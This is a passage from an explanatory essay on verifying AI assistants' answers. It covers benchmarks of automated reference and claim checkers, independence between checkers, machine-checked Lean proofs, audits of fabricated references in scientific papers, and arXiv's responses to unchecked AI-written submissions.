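Xu and colleagues also asked the 13 models in their study to judge references. Each model saw 100 references from the published papers, one at a time, with web search turned on. Half of the references were valid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. Baidu's ERNIE did best, at 56%, but only because it rejected almost everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. GPT-5 scored 36%. The invalid references had already got past authors and reviewers, so they may have been unusually convincing.

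Some newer models did much better on a different test. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared language models and rule-based tools on 1,119 references to machine learning papers. Most of the bad references were real ones that had been altered, such as by swapping the authors or changing a word in the title. The table's last two columns apply each checker's results to the example above, with ten bad references in 1,000 and two minutes per flag.

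| Checker | Bad references caught | Valid references flagged | Flags per 1,000 | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier lookup only | 22% | 4% | 45 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 54 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 162 | 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 169 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% | 233 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 483 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 704 | 23.5 |
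| bibtex-updater (rule-based) | 82% | 5% | 59 | 2.0 |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 47 | 1.6 |

The simple lookup tests only whether a reference's identifier leads somewhere, so it misses a bad reference that has a working identifier or none at all. Bibtex-updater also compares the other details with database records. In the combined version, it settles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. This combination produced the best results in the table, but Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the test, so they treat its results as an upper bound.

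Letting a language model search databases freely worked less well. GPT-5.1 caught more bad references with searches than without, but it also wrongly flagged nearly half of the valid ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although real papers are often missing from some databases. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when it is missing from every database or when its details conflict with a record.

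On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% to 76%, probably because many of the papers were newer than its training data. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no increase. The exact rates in the table are uncertain for all the language models, because rewording the prompt changed a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a person still has to review every flag. They were writing about conferences, where a flag amounts to an accusation against a named author. ICLR, a large AI conference, ran an automated reference checker in 2026 and reported a significant rate of false alarms. When someone is checking an assistant's answer, a false alarm takes only a couple of minutes to resolve, so a checker that flags too much may still be worth using.

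### Judging whether the source supports the claim

When the reference is real, the software has to compare the claim with the source. He and colleagues found that the sentence containing a citation is often a poor starting point, because it may mix the source's findings with the writer's own opinions. Their system therefore rewrites the claim before checking it. Take the invented sentence "Exercise lowers blood pressure and improves sleep [12], so schools should offer more of it." The system handles it in six steps:

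1. It keeps only the part that the citation should support, and drops the advice about schools.
2. It rewrites that part so that it begins with "The study", since models sometimes fail to connect an author's name with the paper in front of them.
3. It puts all the remaining claims into one sentence joined by "and": "The study found that exercise lowers blood pressure and improves sleep."
4. A language model reads the full paper and selects up to ten sentences that bear on the claim.
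5. Software matches each selected sentence to the paper's text, in case the model changed the wording.
6. Another model labels the citation as accurate, a minor error or a major error.

Having a model check a citation costs about 1.2 cents, or about $12 for a thousand citations, so price is hardly an obstacle. Most of that cost comes from the model reading the whole paper.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. He and colleagues tested 18 models on 144 citations and scored them with F1, averaged over the three labels. The system raised the average for large language models from 0.47 to 0.56, and the best score was 0.69. When people rewrote the claims and selected the evidence instead, the average rose only to 0.57, so most of the remaining difficulty seems to lie in judging whether the evidence supports the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that in law, too, judging support remained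 hard even after the right document had been identified. He and colleagues recommend their system for screening, with experts reviewing the citations it labels as major errors.

Two automatic judges can also produce nearly the same average while disagreeing about individual citations. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), one judge rated 51.2% of 9,226 claims as supported and another rated 52.1% as supported, but they disagreed on a quarter of the claims, so at least one judge was wrong about at least an eighth of them. Such judges may be good enough to estimate how often a system's citations fail, but a reader needs to know which ones fail.

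Results are better on some tasks. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a model's labels for citations in Chinese legal reports agreed closely with an expert's, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. The two judges in the previous example scored 0.50 on the same scale.

### Judging whether the claim is true

An outdated or disputed source can support a false claim, so checking whether a claim is true means looking beyond the cited source. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduces an AI agent that does this for deep research reports. The agent reads the report for context, searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It then goes back to each document with questions about details the summary left out. If the evidence is still too weak, it searches again.

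The agent judged 83.4% of 621 claims correctly with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. Older fact-checking programs, which mostly compare claims with short search excerpts, reached 58.5% at best. The GPT-4.1 version cost $1.16 per claim, about a hundred times as much as He and colleagues' check for support. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to 21 cents and the accuracy to 76.3%.

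Huang and colleagues needed correct labels to score the agent, but even experts struggled to provide them. They recruited PhD-level specialists to judge claims from AI reports on research questions the specialists had proposed, in fields where they had published. The test included 143 claims with known answers, and the researchers had introduced an error into 120 of them. Without help, the experts judged only 60.8% of these claims correctly, which means they made about 56 mistakes. Only 23 claims were unaltered, so at least 33 of the mistakes must have been on altered claims.

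The researchers chose difficult claims and planted realistic errors, so experts are probably wrong less often in ordinary work. But the result is a problem for any test that treats one expert's labels as the truth. If 39% of the labels are wrong, a perfect checker would score only 61%, and a checker that made the same mistakes as the expert would score higher.

The experts did much better when they audited an agent's work, reaching 90.9% accuracy on the known-answer claims after three more rounds. In each round, they saw the agent's verdict and reasons wherever it disagreed with the current label, and decided whether to change the label. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same claims again, which can't be ruled out because no group rechecked them without an agent's help.

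Some of the labels used to score the agent were ones it had proposed and the experts had accepted, which could have inflated its score. But on two outside collections of claims, its labels matched the existing ones 82% and 85% of the time.

Building the collection of 944 claims took more than 400 expert-hours, or about 25 minutes per claim across all the rounds. The two minutes assumed in the break-even examples may be enough to check a citation, but far too short to decide whether a difficult claim is true.

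### When the checker shares the writer's errors

A second opinion helps most when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. In the first audit round of *DeepFact*, the experts initially judged 61% of the known-answer claims correctly, and the agent judged 73% correctly. After auditing the agent, the experts judged 80% correctly. If the experts' initial errors had been unrelated to the agent's, both would have been wrong on about 10.7% of the claims. Both were actually wrong on 11.2%, so each could often correct the other. But when both were wrong, the audit never produced the right answer.

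Software that uses the same model as the assistant may be much less independent. Both may have learned the same mistake in training, or rely on the same misleading web page. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) also notes that model judges tend to favour their own output. Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors will together miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same errors.

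Even a good checker can miss an error if it receives the same incomplete evidence as the writer. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied an AI assistant that searches a historical archive in New York. The archive had 4,772 matching documents for 1920, but the search tool returned at most 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)". An assistant could easily conclude that there were only 20. Another model comparing that answer with the search results would find nothing wrong.

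Jeffries tested this with 30 false answers about what a search had covered, how many results there were or how certain an estimate was. Three models judged each answer. When the tool's output lacked the information needed to spot the error, they accepted the false answer in all 90 judgments. When the output included that information, they rejected it in all 90. In a fourth group of cases, where the assistant confused two kinds of identification number, clearer output made little difference.

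The checkers' verdicts also depended on which question they were asked. Jeffries gave the checkers 46 false answers that assistants had written, along with the missing facts. The checkers still accepted the answers 61% of the time when asked whether the tool's output supported them, but accepted none when asked whether they were correct. Asking about correctness made no difference when the checkers didn't have the missing facts.

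Similarly, a checker that sees only the trials a literature search returned can't confirm that no trial of a drug included children.

### A proof that a computer can check

Mathematics has a much stronger kind of automatic check. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before. Reading it at one line per second would take a person more than two working years. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one program checked it in just over three minutes and another in about 28 minutes.

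The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Nobody had to read it line by line, but people still had to confirm that the computer had checked the right statement. The hypothesis takes only two lines in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had already vetted them. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's proof ended in exactly that statement.

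A small mistake in a statement can change its meaning. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance but is false. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement but reject any attempted proof. A mistake that made a statement easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean could then accept a valid proof that doesn't establish the intended theorem.

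Sometimes the statement takes a long time to check. A Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The accompanying paper can also include claims that the Lean code doesn't prove. For about 38 of 290 OpenAI mathematics papers released with Lean code, the code doesn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem.

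The program that checks the proof can also have bugs. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very effective at finding them. Lean, which de Moura created, now comes with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has its own computer-checked proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that people use several checkers because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others too. Extra checks help for the same reason in *DeepFact*, where the experts and the agent make largely unrelated errors.

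### Why claims about the literature have no such check

A Lean proof contains the whole argument, and the theorem it proves has one exact meaning. A sentence such as "the evidence favours this treatment" has neither property. Before a computer could check it, somebody would have to write exact rules for choosing and weighing the studies. People can reasonably disagree about those rules, and a computer couldn't determine who was right.

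A computer can check every step of a proof from the axioms, but it also can't tell from a paper whether the researchers measured blood pressure correctly or left out patients who did badly. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways to verify research, with formal proof at the top, software tests and physical experiments next, and a model's opinion near the bottom. Even in computing research, where others can rerun an experiment, the records needed to reproduce a run are often missing. Of 24 automated research systems examined in the paper, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released these records.

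Software can check some parts of a claim with near certainty. Suppose an assistant writes that 24 of the 200 patients in a trial, or 12%, stopped taking a drug because of side effects, and quotes the paper. A program can find the paper in a database, match the quotation word for word and confirm that 24 is 12% of 200. The reader still has to judge whether the drug caused those side effects and whether 12% is high for patients like these.

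## What happens when answers are not checked?

Software can look up references and match quotations, but someone has to decide to run it or open the paper. Researchers often delay or skip these checks, and some errors end up in published papers.

### How researchers decide

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 11 doctoral students and 5 postdoctoral researchers use AI assistants on research tasks they had already planned to do. Each participant worked for half an hour on a video call, thinking aloud, and then answered questions. They didn't know at first that the study was about checking, so they had no special reason to be careful. Eleven of the 16 used ChatGPT, mostly with GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

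Participants usually checked an answer when something looked wrong. One noticed that the assistant had merged two items from a list in the paper. Another thought a summary didn't use the authors' language. Bold statements without a reference also made participants suspicious, as did answers that cited at most five sources in the text but listed many more, 33 in one case.

Several of these signs are visible only to someone who knows the paper or the subject. Illingworth, for example, caught the invented 27% only because he knew the paper. When the study's participants asked for a summary of a paper they knew, they checked the parts that conflicted with what they remembered, but they often accepted summaries of papers that were new to them because they thought assistants summarised well and checking wasn't worth the effort. Only four participants summarised papers, which is too few to tell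 how common this is.

Six participants noticed inaccuracies but didn't check them. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of GPT-4 but decided it made no difference. The same person did check where the paper's data came from, because the purpose of the task was to understand the dataset.

A successful check could also lead a participant to stop checking. One participant looked up a quotation, found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph, and accepted the next two quotations without looking them up. A strict checker would have rejected the first quotation because the paper doesn't contain it as continuous text. Even if it had been exact, one clean check is consistent with an error rate as high as 95%, by the earlier formula.

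Six participants said they would check later, when they needed the information for a paper, thesis or other research. This can save time, since researchers never use much of what they read. However, Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen. They also cite psychological research showing that information people initially believed keeps influencing their reasoning. An unchecked answer can affect which papers a researcher reads next, even if none of it appears in the final text.

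When participants did open a source, they often struggled to find the passage. One copied "mind perception theory" from ChatGPT's answer and searched the paper for it, but found nothing until they removed the word "theory". Others never found the passage, either because they couldn't remember the assistant's exact wording or because the assistant had reworded the paper. In the timed studies, paraphrased answers took longer to check than quoted ones because of this same extra work.

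Errors can also make researchers discard useful papers. Consensus, a research search tool, wrongly labelled a paper that one participant had opened as a systematic review. The participant was not interested in systematic reviews, so they trusted the label and rejected the paper. Nobody reading the finished work could detect this error, because the rejected paper would not be cited.

Nine participants said they didn't trust language models, but used them anyway because the models were useful. General distrust evidently doesn't ensure that people check answers. Similarly, people in the laboratory accepted many wrong answers even when their task was to judge them. The recordings can't show how often participants skipped a check, because people usually don't voice a quick decision not to check.

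### How many fabricated references reach the literature?

Two large audits published in May 2026 looked for fabricated references in scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. Most of the papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which post papers before peer review. The rest were a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of published biomedical research.

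Their software searched two academic databases for the title of each reference and matched 95.1% of them. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and cleaned up garbled titles for another search. Finally, the software looked for the remaining titles on Google Scholar.

Some real references still had no match, so Zhao and colleagues estimated fabrications by measuring how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before ChatGPT. If 1% of references had been unmatched before and 1.4% were unmatched now, they would attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to AI. This method controls for false positives in the total but can't show which references are fabricated.

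The unit in this audit is the reference. The table gives the estimates for August 2025.

| Collection | Fabricated share of references | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimated that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year. They call this estimate conservative because a reference with a real title and invented authors would pass their check. But the method also assumes that ordinary mismatches stayed as common as before. If authors began citing more material that databases don't cover, some of the increase could be unrelated to AI. Fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing did have more fabricated references, with a correlation of 0.44, which supports the researchers'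 explanation.

The fabricated references were spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. One would expect this pattern if many researchers accept an assistant's suggestions and miss the occasional bad one. Affected papers also tended to come from less experienced researchers. On arXiv, their last authors had previously published 62% fewer papers than last authors on similar papers without unmatched references. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people who know less of the literature find it harder to recognise an invented paper.

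The second audit, *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), is a letter in *The Lancet* and the source of the earlier figure of one paper in 277. It covered 2.5 million papers that PubMed Central had released between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. Software checked only the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, comparing the details in each with the record for that identifier and flagging mismatches. Further filters, including a language model, removed mismatches caused by formatting problems or loosely worded titles. A remaining reference counted as fabricated only if its title was missing from PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.

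To measure false positives, three people reviewed 500 entries without seeing the software's verdicts. They put the software's precision at 91%, meaning about nine in a hundred references it called fabricated were not. The review didn't measure how many fabricated references the software missed. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, said the letter left out considerable detail about its methods, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

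The letter reports both affected papers and fabricated references, which are easy to confuse. In the first seven weeks of 2026, one in 277 papers contained at least one fabricated reference, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. That is about 36 affected papers per 10,000. The letter also gives a rate of 56.9 per 10,000 papers, which counts fabricated references, as the figure caption in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* shows. The two figures are consistent if an affected paper has about 1.6 fabricated references on average. Over the whole period, the audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or one in every 24,000 references checked.

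In the same unit, the two audits' rates of fabricated references differ almost 19-fold. The Lancet audit checked about 39 references per paper, so its rate for early 2026 is roughly one reference in 6,900. Zhao and colleagues estimate one in 370 for PubMed Central in August 2025. The most likely reason for the gap is that the Lancet audit left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. Most of these were websites, books and similar sources, but an invented paper has no identifier of its own, so many fabrications were probably among them. The Lancet rate is therefore probably far too low as an estimate of all fabricated references, though the audit is better evidence about the particular papers it identified.

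Moderators and reviewers catch only some fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got through moderation, which isn't designed to check reference lists. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to the versions journals later published, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there.

### Citation errors before AI

The audits don't support treating a fabricated reference in one paper out of 277 as a minor addition to the citation errors people made before AI. Topaz and colleagues found only about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, and the rate has since risen more than twelvefold. Even the 2023 rate doesn't reflect human error alone, because ChatGPT was already available.

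The argument is much stronger for errors about real papers. Tahmasebi and colleagues cited a 15% error rate for human data extraction, nearly eight times the share of fabricated references on SSRN, which had the highest share of the four collections. Most of those extraction errors are minor, though, and copying data into a table is a different task from citing a paper in an argument. People also spread an unsupported claim widely without AI by misciting a 1980 letter on opioids. Readers therefore had good reason to check important citations before language models existed.

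Neither audit looked for unsupported citations, which assistants produce much more often than fabricated ones. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that fabricated references are a smaller problem than AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete, which researchers are far from being able to detect.

### Who pays for a skipped check?

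An author who skips a check saves time, but somebody else may have to spend it later. Ma argues that AI has made this more common by making plausible papers easier to write without making them easier to check to the same degree. Writing a paper used to take enough expertise and labour to deter many people from producing unreliable ones, which gave readers some reason to trust a paper before they had checked it.

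Ma also points out that an author sets out an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to spend time checking it. If an author saves two minutes by not looking up a reference that turns out to be fabricated, and 30 readers each spend two minutes looking for it, the readers lose an hour in total.

The author doesn't know in advance which reference is bad, so a fairer comparison includes the time to check the whole list. Checking 40 references at two minutes each takes 80 minutes. If two are fabricated and 30 readers spend two minutes looking for each one, the readers lose 120 minutes, which is more than the author's check would have taken. The break-even point is 20 readers per fabricated reference, and many papers never have that many careful readers.

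The balance changes if readers stop trusting authors and look up the sound references too. A reader who checks all 40 spends as long as the author would have, and two such readers spend twice as long. The author's check can spare them this work only if they can tell that it took place.

Readers who don't check an answer may pass on its errors. According to Columbia Nursing, other papers already cite some of the fabricated references that the Lancet audit found, and some appear in systematic reviews that inform medical care. Someone who finds one of these references in a review may have to trace it through two papers.

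Unchecked answers make extra work for reviewers, editors and moderators before they reach any reader. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Spending two extra minutes on each submission would take about 1,345 hours a month, and arXiv's moderators are volunteers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told 404 Media that a fairly small share of authors take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time (Gault, 2026). As a result, other authors' good papers can wait days or weeks.

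Reviewers can also leave the checking to others. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. If a paper's authors and reviewers both rely on unchecked AI output, the first person to check it may be a reader.

Better models would reduce errors, but Ma doubts this would be enough. Careless authors and paper mills, which produce fake papers for sale, can keep using cheap, unreliable systems as long as journals and employers reward plausible papers. A better writing tool also lets one person produce many more papers, but a better checking tool still has to examine each one separately.

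### What publishers do about fabricated references

Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns papers with suspect references to their authors. It usually rejects a paper if the suspect references make up more than a small proportion of its citations or seriously damage its integrity. PLOS was exploring software to screen references across all its journals. PLOS doesn't automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent, which the researcher's institution has to judge. Some conferences, including ICLR, also screen references.

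When Topaz and colleagues carried out their audit, publishers had not corrected, retracted or otherwise acted on 98.4% of the affected papers. Some of those papers were only weeks old, so publishers had hardly had time to act, but others dated from 2023.

Editors and researchers disagree about how to penalize papers with fabricated references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue that a journal should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They say that authors are responsible for everything in a paper and that retractions might make others check more carefully. Topaz would retract a paper only if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions. One paper in the audit had 18 fabricated references out of 30, but 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. Topaz thinks many of these were honest mistakes.

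Much of this disagreement is about what a fabricated reference shows. If the reference supports a passing remark, removing it leaves the results unchanged, and a correction seems sufficient. But it also shows that the authors didn't look up at least one source, which is a reason to doubt the others. Retracting the paper would punish the carelessness without establishing whether anything else in it is wrong. Checking the remaining references first would help an editor choose between a correction and a retraction, though someone other than the authors would again have to spend the time.

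Topaz and colleagues recommend that publishers run automated reference checks before peer review. One check at that stage can spare reviewers and all later readers from looking for papers that don't exist. Such checks would do little to catch citations of real papers that don't support the claim.

### arXiv's new rules

arXiv has tightened its rules four times in about a year:

- In October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review. The Decoder notes that arXiv lacks the resources for thorough quality checks and now relies more on outside reviewers. The rule therefore moves some of the checking to journals and conferences.
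- In January 2026, it began requiring new authors to have an endorsement from an established arXiv author. An academic email address had previously been enough.
- In May 2026, it announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check AI output.
- On 1 October 2026, it limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time.

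arXiv's ban is the rule most directly concerned with checking. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, lists hallucinated references, leftover comments from the AI and placeholder data among the examples of evidence that authors didn't check the AI's output. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's paper before arXiv will take it. Dietterich reasoned that if authors didn't check the AI's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper", according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*.

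arXiv's ban gives authors a much stronger reason to spend two minutes checking a reference, but only if they expect to be caught. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quotes doubts about whether arXiv's staff can enforce the policy at such a scale. The policy's examples are also the easiest failures to prove, while an author who misrepresents a real paper leaves no comparable evidence.

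The October cap limits how much one person can submit, whether or not they have checked it. Boboris calls it a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Boboris explains that before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded it.

Teams can easily get around the cap because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different members submit, which someone working alone can't do. Avasthi (2026), who writes about open science, objects that rejected papers count towards the limit and that volunteers' time now determines how much research arXiv can publish. The cap also applies regardless of quality, so a careful researcher with three good papers in a month has to delay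 one, even though two bad papers would be within the limit.

Submissions didn't fall in the first month of the author cap. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average monthly growth of a little under 3% over the previous two years. One month is too short to judge the cap, and submissions might have risen even faster without it. We also can't tell from the total whether moderators spent less time on authors who submit many poor papers, or whether authors checked their work more carefully. Zhao and colleagues' method could help answer the question about checking, but their data end in August 2025, before the first of these rules.
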